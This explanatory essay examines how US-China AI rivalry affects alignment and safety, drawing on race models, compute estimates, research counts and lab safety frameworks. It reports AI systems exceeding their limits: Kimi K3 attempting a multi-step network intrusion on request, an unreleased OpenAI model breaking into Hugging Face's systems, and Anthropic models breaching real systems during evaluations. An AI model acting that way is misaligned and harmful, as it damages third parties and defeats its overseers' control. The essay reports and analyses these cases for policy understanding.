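# How Great-Power Competition over AI Affects Alignment and Safety

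## The competition, the safety problem and the argument linking them

Great-power competition over artificial intelligence is the contest between the United States and China for the economic, military and political advantages that AI may bring. The two countries build the most capable AI systems in the world, and they are doing so before anyone knows how to make such systems reliably safe. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, puts leading scientists in Shanghai and Silicon Valley in the same position here: none of them can say how to keep the technology safe as it grows more powerful. (Matt Sheehan studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank.)

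People who work on AI policy disagree about whether great-power competition makes the AI safety problem harder. Some think it pushes developers to hurry and keep secrets. Others think it brings money and attention to safety, or that a country with a comfortable lead can take the time to be careful.

### Alignment and safety

Value alignment, or alignment, means getting an AI system to pursue the goals and respect the values its makers or users intend, including in situations nobody tested. Those untested situations cause most of the difficulty. Developers train a modern system on vast amounts of data rather than writing out its behavior line by line, and they cannot properly interpret its internal calculations. Harvard International Review's 2023 article *A Race to Extinction* gives the example of a system trained to pick strawberries that may have learned to pick the nearest red object.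 Its makers might find out only when somebody uses it near red peppers.

AI safety is the wider work of preventing serious harm from AI systems. It includes alignment, security, human oversight and testing for dangerous abilities. A system that does exactly what its user wants can still be unsafe, for example if the user wants to commit a robbery.

A test from the summer of 2026 shows that both are far from solved. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released a model called Kimi K3 on July 16. A week later, two government bodies that test AI models, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The testers put the model inside a simulated company network of about 20 machines and had it attempt a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20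 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the attack in one attempt out of ten. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The network had no defenders and contained a deliberate way in, so the result applies to small, badly protected systems and probably not to well-defended ones such as a bank's.

The testers switched off the American models' outer safeguards so that refusals would not hide what the models could do, and the best of these models averaged 28.5 steps. Kimi K3 is clearly a safety failure, because it has a dangerous skill and will use it on request. The American result has more to do with alignment. The companies presumably want their models to refuse to break into networks, but they rely at least partly on a layer around the model that an operator can turn off. They would need that layer less if they knew how to train the model itself to refuse reliably.

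Alignment also involves two questions that people often confuse: the technical question of how to make a system follow any chosen values at all, and the political and moral question of whose values it should follow. Rivals can use the same answers to the technical question. A method that stops a system from confusing strawberries with peppers works as well in Beijing as in California. But they may never agree on whose values to choose. Sheehan notes that China's early AI rules were meant to protect the state's existing controls on information, and that many parts of the Chinese approach conflict with American ideas of free speech. Still, whether a government wants chatbots to respect censorship or speak freely, it needs them to behave as their trainers intended.

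Either country can pass on a technique for detecting dangerous behavior without accepting the other's values, and each has a selfish reason to do so, since an AI disaster in one could spill into the other. As a rule of thumb, Sheehan suggests that if a technique made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, the United States would probably want even its adversaries to adopt it. The drawback is the added capability. Researchers call this a capability spillover, a gain in a system's power that comes as a side effect of safety research. Sheehan concedes that testing for a dangerous ability can be close to learning how to build it. A harder objection is that better control makes a system more useful to its owner, for surveillance or weapons as much as for medicine, so an American official who fears a well-controlled Chinese model more than a badly controlled one would share very little.

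### Where the two countries stand

A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of general capability anyone has reached, and by most measures the frontier is American. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, combines the results of many tests into a single index. On that index, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. CAISI put DeepSeek V4, a leading Chinese model of spring 2026, about eight months behind. In November, Dan Wang estimated the American lead at six to nine months in *America and China*, a Hoover Institution commentary published in Freedom Frequency.

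Not everybody accepts these numbers. When Kimi K3 appeared, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the American lead might have disappeared. On Arena, a popular ranking of chatbots, the model had finished ahead of Opus 4.8, which was the flagship of the American company Anthropic until June, and it cost 40 percent less. In late October, 박's *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권* (2026), a report in a Korean technology newspaper, placed Kimi K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, fourth on the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, three points behind the best American model. The joint cyber assessment, however, found Kimi K3 well behind the leading American models. A plausible explanation is that Chinese models come closest on the short tasks people commonly try and fall further behind on long, difficult ones, but a handful of tests cannot establish that.

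The gap in computing power is much wider. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) examined a site in Inner Mongolia that is probably one of the largest AI data centers in China. They identified the type, size and number of its cooling units from satellite photographs, calculated how much power the computers inside could draw, and used Huawei's chip sales to infer which chips were probably installed. They estimated that the site holds about 113,000 working Huawei chips, equivalent to about 81,000 Nvidia H100s, the industry's standard chip for comparison. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee and the largest in the world, has about 14 times as much capacity. The estimate is rough, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, but even the top of that range is only about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity. Epoch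 AI's running entry on the site, *Huawei Horinger*, projects growth to about 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028.

This ratio compares only two data centers, and the national ratios differ from it. Wang estimates that the United States has roughly seven times China's computing capacity. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce about a twenty-fifth of the computing power that Nvidia does. Their figure compares the output of two suppliers, and Chinese labs also rent or smuggle foreign chips. US export controls account for much of China's shortage of computing power, because they bar it from the most advanced chips and the machines to make them. China has the advantage in electricity. By Wang's figures, it has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity since 2020, compared with roughly 200 in the United States.

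A lead of only months is a little surprising given so large a gap in hardware. Wang credits Chinese engineers' work on more efficient software, as well as distillation, which is the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The US and Chinese governments are now trading accusations over distillation.

The countries also differ in how they release their models. Most American frontier models are closed, meaning that customers can use them but cannot obtain the model itself. China's best-known labs publish open weights, the model's trained parameters, so that anyone can run, study or alter it. According to Guangming Online's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), a Chinese state media article, Chinese models made up 41 percent of a year's downloads from Hugging Face, a large site for sharing models. A Chinese-language summary of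 Hugging Face's autumn report, 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026), reports that the leading open models match closed ones after two to five months, at about a tenth of the price for some uses. Epoch AI estimates that the delay has averaged four months since January 2026. Open weights can help safety because researchers anywhere can examine the model, but they also let people remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

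Both governments tie AI to national power. President Trump has repeatedly said that the nation leading in AI "wins", according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), and has warned that regulation would help China. The administration's 2025 AI Action Plan opens by declaring a race for global dominance. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, describes testing Chinese models as part of its effort to secure American leadership. In 2017 Beijing set a goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030, but its recent plans focus on factories, services and an aging population. China's top planning body has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity.

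### Competition, race or arms race

Those Chinese plans are the basis of a serious objection to talking about a race at all. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, traces how American companies have used the idea. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that matches people at all kinds of mental work.) One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a campaign against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests before the release of powerful models. The campaign warned on its website that the bill would let China take the lead.

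The race story could be true even though companies profit from it. To argue that it is false, Transformer points to what Beijing has done. China's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive AI strategy, never mentions AGI, and the latest five-year plan contains only a promise to explore paths toward it. The government has made no concerted move to pool the country's computing power, which a serious state project would need. This is decent evidence about the Chinese state but weaker evidence about Chinese labs, since the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, though on much smaller budgets. The article quotes Sheehan as a critic of the race story who worries that it gives American officials an unrealistic picture of China. Yet Sheehan's own July 2026 essay opens by describing an accelerating race to build the most powerful systems first. The two statements are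 consistent if the labs are racing to make better models while Beijing has no particular end point in mind.

Some of the disagreement arises because people use "competition," "race" and "arms race" to mean different things. Competition means that both countries want things they cannot both fully have, such as customers, influence or military advantage. In a race, each side develops as fast as possible because its rival might otherwise get there first. An arms race is a race for military strength, in which each side builds up its forces because the other's buildup looks like a threat. David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, described victory as a world running on American technology instead of Chinese. That is competition for market share, in which a company that ships six months late loses sales. People who expect AGI soon, and who expect its first owner to gain lasting power over everyone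 else, have in mind a race in which six months could decide the outcome. AI's military uses add an element of an arms race, but unlike missiles, the same models also write software and answer customers' questions.

On present evidence, competition is beyond dispute and the leading labs are probably racing each other, but it has not been proven that the Chinese state is racing toward AGI.

The last point is only partly reassuring, because one side can race even if the other is not. In the late 1950s American policymakers feared that the Soviet Union had more nuclear-capable missiles, and they expanded their own arsenal to catch up. By the early 1960s it was clear that the United States had been ahead. Harvard International Review applies this "missile gap" to AI, arguing that the belief in a race may be enough to make companies and governments cut corners, whatever the rival is doing. The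 rival may then notice them rushing and start to race too.

### The argument that rivalry harms safety

The pessimistic case has four steps.

1. Racing moves effort from safety to speed.
2. Rivalry cuts the flow of safety knowledge between countries.
3. Fewer and less varied researchers then examine each system.
4. Safety therefore falls further behind capability.

Step 1 rests on the fact that making a system safer takes time, money, computing power or performance that could have helped the developer get ahead. Harvard International Review adds that the faster capabilities advance, the less time there is to learn how to align AI systems.

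Step 2 covers both official secrecy and the suspicion that now attaches to ordinary contact. Transformer reports that conservatives accused Senator Bernie Sanders of "schmoozing" when he appeared on a panel with two Chinese scientists to call for cooperation on AI. People in China who argue for safety guardrails are affected too. At a meeting in Shanghai, a Chinese participant said the Action Plan's opening line about dominance made life very hard for them.

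Step 3 follows if researchers cannot access the systems their rivals build. Anthropic and OpenAI both restrict access in China. Excluding Chinese researchers would leave fewer people looking for faults and less variety in their views, because several prominent Chinese scientists hold different views of where AI is going. Zhu Songchun and Andrew Yao, for instance, think general intelligence needs a body that acts in the physical world, and a researcher with that view might look for faults that a chatbot specialist would miss.

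Step 4 does not follow from the other three steps alone. The pessimist claims that rivalry widens the gap between the capability of the best systems (*C*) and the highest level of capability that existing methods can make safe (*S*). Whether it does depends on how fast *C* and *S* each grow. Rivalry could double the amount of safety research and still leave the world worse off if capability sped up by more. It could also slow safety work and do no net harm if secrecy and export controls held capability back just as much. Counting safety papers or canceled meetings is therefore not enough to show whether rivalry widens the gap.

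Opponents of the argument make several claims, not all of which depend on one another. One is that rivalry prompts safety work that nobody would otherwise do. The Kimi K3 assessment offers some support for this. The Action Plan, a document about dominance, directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese frontier models, and within a week of the model's release the public had an outside evaluation, meaning a test by people who do not work for the developer. Competition also produces some openness, which complicates step 3. Chinese labs win users by publishing weights that any researcher can study, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that the United States needs more open models of its own to counter them.

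A second claim is that fear of disaster restrains both sides. Sheehan expects each government to act on safety for its own national security, whatever the other does. Sheehan also points out that China has built the world's most detailed AI regulations over four years without dramatically slowing its industry. A government has good reason for caution if an unsafe system would hurt its own country first, but less reason if its country would keep the gains from winning while everyone shared the danger.

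The remaining claim is that a country far enough ahead can slow down for safety without losing its place. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants both a lead and a slowdown. In a September 2026 essay, he called for slower AI development on safety grounds and urged the United States to hold back China's progress, partly by keeping its chip restrictions. He acknowledged that slowing capability worldwide so that safety can keep up "will require cooperation with China". China's foreign ministry replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt AI governance.

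## Why a race can reward cutting safety

The pessimistic case begins with what a developer gives up to make a system safer. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) states that building AGI without regard for safety is faster and easier than building it safely.

The expense of safety alone does not start a race to the bottom. Airlines pay for maintenance because a crash could ruin them, and an AI developer that would suffer from its own disaster has the same reason to be careful. Several formal models offer an explanation for why such a developer would still knowingly run a large risk. These models cannot be used to estimate how likely a disaster is, because most of their numbers are assumptions, but they do show which conditions would make a careful developer careless.

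### The Armstrong model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first true AI, which is assumed to be powerful enough to transform the world. Each team has a fixed capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. Its system works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

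The subtraction means that complete safety offsets one unit of capability. A team with a capability lead of 0.3 could therefore adopt three tenths of complete safety and still tie with a runner-up that took no precautions.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its system is safe, 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, and 0 if anybody's system causes a disaster. Enmity, *e*, is how much worse a team rates a rival's safe win than its own. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks losing to a safe rival is as bad as a disaster.

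Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and call the leader's margin over the runner-up Δ. The leader's choice of safety follows from what the runner-up would do about it:

1. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can overtake it only by going just below *s* − Δ.
2. By overtaking, the runner-up gets a payoff of about *s* − Δ, because that is now the chance that the winning system is safe.
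3. By holding back, it gets *s*(1 − *e*), the chance that the leader's system is safe times the value of a rival's success.
4. It holds back as long as *s* − Δ ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.
5. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing, so it chooses Δ/*e*, or 1 if Δ/*e* is greater than 1.

Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula and briefly explain the runner-up's reasoning. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) uses the formula in a model of competing firms.

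With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the risk of disaster is 70 percent. With an enmity of 0.5, the leader can choose 0.6 and still win, and the risk falls to 40 percent. In that second case, the runner-up could win by cutting its safety to 0.3, but it would gain nothing, because winning would be worth 0.3 and losing is also worth 0.3 (0.6 × 0.5). If the leader tried 0.7, the runner-up would cut its safety enough to win, because winning would be worth almost 0.4 and losing only 0.35.

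The top team always wins in this model, but a runner-up close enough to try to overtake it still makes the world more dangerous. Strictly speaking, Δ/*e* is the upper limit on how much safety the leader can maintain. If the leader expects the runner-up to gamble even on terms the runner-up would regret, lower levels of safety can also be stable, and the risk in the second example could settle anywhere between 40 and 70 percent. Armstrong and colleagues use the safest of these outcomes.

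More teams make things worse because they shrink the lead. The model draws each team's capability at random from a range between 0 and some maximum, *μ*. Dropping *n* random points on a line of length *μ* cuts it into *n* + 1 pieces that are equally long on average, so the average distance between the best team and the second best is *μ*/(*n* + 1). With *μ* = 1, the paper's formulas give these results:

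| Teams | Average lead | Average disaster risk, *e* = 1 | Average disaster risk, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 67% | 42% |
| 3 | 0.25 | 75% | 53% |
| 5 | 0.17 | 83% | 67% |
| 10 | 0.09 | 91% | 82% |

A wider range of capabilities among the teams lowers the risk, because skill then matters more than cutting corners. Doubling that range, *μ*, lowers the risk exactly as much as halving enmity does. Surprisingly, the paper also finds that the risk is lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own.

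### A race among imitators

Real developers may not reason as neatly as Armstrong's teams. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) instead uses evolutionary game theory, in which players copy whoever is doing better. Its race has many rounds, each bringing a small profit, and whoever finishes first takes a large prize. Precautions reduce a safe player's earnings in every round, while an unsafe player skips them and moves faster. An unsafe player may lose everything it has earned, and the chance of this rises with the share of rounds in which it skipped precautions. Inspectors may also catch it, and it then earns nothing for that round.

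In a short race the prize matters far more than the profits along the way. Let *r* be the risk that a player who never takes precautions loses everything, and let *k* be that player's speed relative to a safe player's. Two players split the prize whether both are safe or both are unsafe, but unsafe players finish *k* times as fast and keep their winnings only with probability 1 − *r*. Everyone is therefore better off if all players are safe when *r* is above 1 − 1/*k*. If unsafe players are 1.5 times as fast, that threshold is 33 percent.

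An unsafe player takes the whole prize when matched with a safe one, while two players who make the same choice each get half. Safety therefore spreads only when *r* is above 1 − 1/(3*k*), or 78 percent in the same example. When *r* is between 33 and 78 percent, unsafe play spreads as players copy one another, even though all of them would earn more if all were safe. With five players, the upper limit rises to 94 percent because a bigger group is more likely to contain an unsafe player who beats the rest.

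Regulation that enforces safety helps in that middle zone. Above it, players end up acting safely even without regulation. Below it, Han and colleagues find that regulation does harm, because everybody gains from arriving sooner. Regulation can't do this kind of harm in the Armstrong model, where the only benefit of arriving early is beating the other players.

In a long race, the advice reverses. The prize is so distant that players care mostly about the profit from each round, and safe behavior can spread even where the risk is too small to justify the cost of safety. With the paper's illustrative costs and profits and no inspections, players who start out safe and then copy their rival's last move do better than reckless ones once the risk passes 25 percent. But until the risk reaches 50 percent, everyone would earn more if all players were reckless. Between those two levels, Han and colleagues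 would have governments encourage risk-taking.

This analysis counts only the racers' earnings and leaves out harm to the public. Han and colleagues checked what happens when one racer's disaster also hits its competitors, and the thresholds for a short race stayed the same. If a disaster also hurt people outside the race, universal safety would be the better outcome at risks well below 33 percent. The finding that regulation can do harm is therefore sound when the disaster is a failed product, but much weaker when it is a catastrophe.

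### More competitors

In the model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and the industry's total resources are fixed. When more firms share that total, more of it goes to speed. This mechanism differs from Armstrong's shrinking lead, so it is somewhat reassuring that both lead to the same conclusion.

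The paper also finds that when the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they keep racing even though they expect achieving AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in an article by the University of Chicago's policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had raced, so the firm may as well race and hope to win.

In the model, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on risk depends on whether the number of competitors is above or below a critical number. With few competitors, richer firms may spend enough of the extra money on safety to make the outcome safer. UChicago Harris concludes that restricting computing power does not always help. The model covers firms, not export controls, but it gives good reason to doubt that denying a developer chips makes it careful.

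Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to quantify the effect of competition. In the model, three labs choose how much computing power to use for capability research while AI systems advance from automating programming to outperforming the best human scientists. If the labs race, this period lasts 18 months and the risk of catastrophe is 75 percent. If they follow a common rule chosen for their joint benefit, it lasts 69 months and the risk is 6 percent. Gan took the 75 percent as an assumption from another group's scenario, so the comparison matters more than either figure. In this model too, adding labs makes each one race harder.

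Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, reran Han's race on networks where a few players compete with many others and most compete with only a few. Unsafe behavior became much less common and regulation less necessary. Spreading the players evenly over a grid made almost no difference, so the effect comes from the unequal number of competitors. The finding could matter for an industry with a few giants and many small firms, but it has little bearing on a race between two superpowers.

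### Safety that pays for itself

The Armstrong and Han models both assume that safety always slows a team down. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) makes the same assumption and calls the slowdown the "alignment tax", a common term. A reader commenting on *AI arms race*, a LessWrong post about the Armstrong paper, objected that teams have to make their systems safe in at least some respects for them to work in the real world. For example, a strawberry-picking robot that grabs peppers is a bad product as well as a badly aligned one.

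Suppose we extend the Armstrong model so that the first 0.4 of safety improves the product enough to avoid any loss of speed. A leader with a lead of 0.3 can then use its whole lead to add another 0.3, reaching a safety level of 0.7 without being overtaken. At an enmity of 1, this reduces the risk of disaster from 70 to 30 percent.

That is a big improvement, but the race still removes the last 0.3, which is the safety that customers do not notice or do not want. Buyers will complain about peppers. They are less likely to complain that a model such as Kimi K3 will attack a computer network on request, and some of them may want a model that does. So the conclusion that racing cuts safety holds only for precautions that put a developer at a competitive disadvantage, and how much that matters depends on how many of the important precautions do.

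Gan also finds that more productive safety research lowers the risk of catastrophe, but that labs offset part of the gain by speeding up, because going fast is now less dangerous. When the research becomes 25 percent more productive, the risk falls from 75 to 66 percent, whereas it would fall to 63 percent if the labs kept to their old pace. When the research becomes twice as productive, the risk falls to 44 percent, compared with 32 percent at the old pace.

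### A prize for second place

Enmity (*e*) depends partly on how much the winner takes. If the runner-up in an AI race would still have a rich economy and a secure government, losing is much less bad than a disaster, and *e* is low. Once *e* is no larger than the lead, the leader can choose complete safety, and the race in Armstrong's model has no effect on safety.

Bova and colleagues studied a way to reduce the effect of enmity, in which firms promise in advance to give a share of any enormous AI profits to good causes. Suppose the winner gives away half and the losers value the donations as much as they would value winning the money themselves. An enmity of 1 then has the same effect as an enmity of 0.5, and with a lead of 0.3 the risk of disaster falls from 70 to 40 percent. If the losers value the donations only half as much, the risk falls only to 55 percent.

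Gan finds an effect of roughly the same size. When the winner's share of the industry's value falls from 50 to 25 percent, labs cut the share of computing power they devote to capability research from 50 to 8 percent, and the risk of catastrophe falls from 75 to 49 percent. Removing the contest for the prize would lower the risk to 12 percent, even though each lab would still ignore most of the danger it creates for the others.

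In these models, the danger depends heavily on the prize, and a world in which second place is comfortable would be much safer. Bova and colleagues argue that firms would often want to sign contracts to share the gains, but they acknowledge that a winner might become powerful enough to disrupt the legal proceedings against it. A similar promise between the United States and China would be even harder to enforce, because no court has authority over them.

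### Misjudging the danger

The teams in Armstrong's model know exactly how safe their systems are. Nobody building frontier AI does, and one team's mistake can lead another to cut safety. In the earlier example, with a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, the leader could maintain a safety level of 0.6. If the runner-up wrongly believes that a system built with no precautions has a 20 percent chance of turning out fine, and raises its estimates for more careful systems to match, gambling looks better to it. To keep it from trying, the leader has to lower its own safety level to 0.35, which raises the true risk from 40 to 65 percent even though the leader has made no mistake.

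Convincing everyone of the danger helps in the Armstrong model, because enmity depends on fear of disaster as well as hostility. Enmity is the gap in value between winning and losing, divided by the gap between winning and disaster. If a government values winning at 10, losing at 0 and disaster at −90, its enmity is 10/100, or 0.1, and a leader racing against it needs a lead of only 0.1 to choose complete safety. Enmity between real governments is probably below 1, since states would likely prefer conquest by other humans to destruction by AI, as *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points out.

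*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each either pause or race, where racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. When the states think losing control of AI would be bad enough compared with losing the race, pausing is in both their interests. When they fear losing control less and are nearly level, both race.

Tan reaches the opposite conclusion. If a catastrophe would hit both sides equally, Tan argues, its size drops out of each side's decision, and a bigger catastrophe only widens the range of conditions in which they rush ahead against their own interests. The conclusions differ because the two models make different assumptions about whether holding back makes anyone safer. In the Armstrong model it does, because a runner-up that holds back leaves the race to a more careful team. Tan assumes that the rival will go ahead anyway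 and that the danger will be just as great when it does, so waiting protects nobody. In a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, by contrast, a large enough danger makes mutual restraint stable. Tan attributes this difference to timing, because their model covers the choice before the race begins and Tan's covers it once the race is under way. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), where two firms can adjust their speed continuously, mutual restraint can also last if the hazard is high enough.

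*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) provides a little evidence on how people behave when they do know the risk. In the experiment, 338 people recruited online played a version of Han's race in pairs. A safe move advanced a player one step and an unsafe move one and a half. Players who won or tied could still lose all their earnings, and this risk was higher the more often they had chosen unsafe moves. The researchers told some pairs that the risk could reach 60 percent and others that it could reach 90. They expected the second group to be more careful but found no significant difference.

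The rival's behavior was a better predictor. Among players who were level and had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe move were nearly twice as high if the rival had just made one. Players who had fallen behind also took more risks. The researchers looked for these patterns after their original predictions had failed, so a second experiment is needed to confirm them. Because every player had a rival, the study cannot show that competition itself made people reckless. Volunteers who might lose a small payment are also a poor stand-in for a government that fears losing its country. The result is still evidence against the idea that telling racers the odds will be enough to make them act safely.

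### Countries made of companies

The hardest problem in applying these models to the United States and China is deciding what counts as a "team". Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two simultaneous AI races, one among a handful of companies and the other between the two superpowers. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports on role-playing exercises in which some races were purely between companies, some were between state-backed companies, and a large minority were directly between states.

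If each country were a single team, the race would have two competitors, and Δ would be America's lead of several months. But an American lab's closest competitor may be another American lab only weeks behind. In that case, the leading lab can't use the several months to be more careful without risking being overtaken by the other American lab.

A government could create room for safety by holding all its labs to the same standard. This would help much more than one company slowing down alone. In Gan's model, when a single lab slows to the pace a common rule would set, its rivals slow only part of the way. But companies have cited foreign competition to argue against such rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes OpenAI's warning that a patchwork of American AI regulations risked "undermining America's leadership position".

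The Armstrong model can handle both races if each rival has its own distance from the leader (Δ) and its own enmity (*e*). The leader must keep every rival from gambling, so its safety level can be no higher than the smallest Δ/*e*. Suppose an American lab is 0.1 ahead of a domestic competitor with an enmity of 0.2, and 0.3 ahead of a Chinese lab with an enmity of 1. The leader could choose a safety level of up to 0.5 if the domestic competitor were its only rival, but the Chinese lab lowers that limit to 0.3, even though it is three times as far behind.

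In this example, great-power rivalry raises the risk of disaster from 50 to 70 percent. If relations improved and the Chinese lab's enmity fell to 0.5, competition with that lab would allow a safety level of 0.6, and the domestic competitor would become the one limiting safety. Improving relations further would not increase safety until the American companies stopped racing each other. Nobody has measured these enmities, and with some other values the foreign rival would make no difference from the start.

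## What racing has done to safety effort in practice

The race models predict that a developer with a rival close behind will cut the precautions that slow it down. Nobody can observe how careful OpenAI or DeepSeek would have been without rivals, so the evidence has to come indirectly from what developers spend on safety, how long they test, what they promise, and whether they hold back when doing so hurts their business. So far that evidence is mixed. Safety research has grown quickly during the rivalry, but the leading American developers have made their promises more conditional, citing their competitors as a reason.

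### How much effort goes into safety

Research papers are the easiest kind of effort to count. ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS are the leading machine learning conferences, and they have accepted 55,794 papers since 2019. A language model that read every title and abstract classed 0.3 percent of the 2019 papers as AI safety, 1.5 percent of the 2023 papers and 8.3 percent of the 2026 papers. (The 2026 figure leaves out NeurIPS.)

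Other counts give quite different shares. A Georgetown University study, described in DailyAI's *Just 2% of AI research is looking at safety* (2024), found that about 2 percent of AI papers from 2017 to 2022 were on safety, with the United States ahead of China. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) drew 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from a set of 9,439 on generative AI, or about 12 percent. The conference count puts reliability in a separate category, which probably explains much of the difference. The upward trend is more trustworthy than any single estimate of the share.

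Over eight years, Google DeepMind staff appear on 107 of the conference safety papers, OpenAI staff on 74 and Anthropic staff on 51. Paper counts like these miss a lot of safety work, because researchers often publish it as blog posts or reports. They are also a poor guide to the companies that are racing, because frontier developers seldom publish the research that makes their best models more capable. A company could therefore raise safety's share of its publications by keeping more of its other work secret.

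Staff time and computing power would be better measures, but developers disclose them only partially. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on the alignment of superhuman systems, and it disbanded the team within a year. Anthropic once set aside 1 percent of computing power for elicitation, the work of getting a model to show everything it can do under test. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company dropped that figure in October 2024 and now asks testers to match the effort a real adversary would make. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring of its models adds a computing overhead of about 20 percent. These figures cover different activities, so they cannot be combined into a safety budget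 for either company.

Public money for AI safety is scarcer. Britain started the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute with £100 million in 2023, and Congress allotted up to $10 million in 2024 to the American institute that became CAISI. These are early budgets, and they exclude any in-kind support, such as access to models before release.

Disclosure has not kept up with research. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that developers of frontier models rarely report results on standard tests of responsible AI, and that transparency about these models fell in 2025 after improving in 2024.

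None of this suggests that safety effort has shrunk in absolute terms. The claim that racing moves effort from safety to speed must therefore mean that without the race, safety would have received more effort or capability would have grown more slowly.

### Less time for testing

In the spring of 2025, The Decoder noted reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4, its flagship model of 2023. This looks like the behavior that models of racing predict, but OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives a more innocent explanation. It says the company now improves its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and needs automated tests that can keep pace, alongside slower examinations by experts. A few days of testing may be enough for a small update to a model that testers already know well, but are less likely to be enough for a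 new model, because automated tests find only the kinds of problem that somebody thought to test for.

Calendar time can mislead in the other direction too. In October 2024 Anthropic doubled the maximum interval between its full assessments from three months to six. The company said the shorter schedule had pushed teams to test often when they should have been improving their tests. To tell whether the change relaxed testing or improved it, an outsider would need to know how many days testers had with the final version of each model, and how many serious problems turned up only after release.

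The accidents of 2026 point to a different weakness in this measure. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, and that Anthropic then discovered its own models had breached real-world systems during their evaluations. A longer wait before release would not have prevented either accident, because the harm happened during testing, so models this capable need precautions well before anyone sets a release date.

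### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a voluntary safety framework listing which abilities would make a model dangerous and which safeguards the company will then put in place. These frameworks contain the most direct evidence that competition affects safety decisions, because both include provisions about competitors.

When OpenAI (2023) released the first version of its Preparedness Framework, it said it was becoming "even more careful" as its systems approached AGI. In the April 2025 update, OpenAI wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective. Fortune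 (2025) reported that the provision drew immediate criticism.

These conditions are stricter than the critics' summary of the clause might suggest, but OpenAI alone decides whether it has met them. One of them also gets easier to meet as rivals become less careful, because a company adds little to the total risk by offering a dangerous ability that is already available from somebody else. Each developer could reason this way in turn, and the industry could end up far less careful than any of them would have chosen.

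Anthropic's policy has changed more. From 2023 the company described it as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards (*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2*, 2025). Under the commitment, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic would pause if it could not put the safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. But the 2023 text left room to loosen the rules in an emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Later versions also let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had crossed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards.

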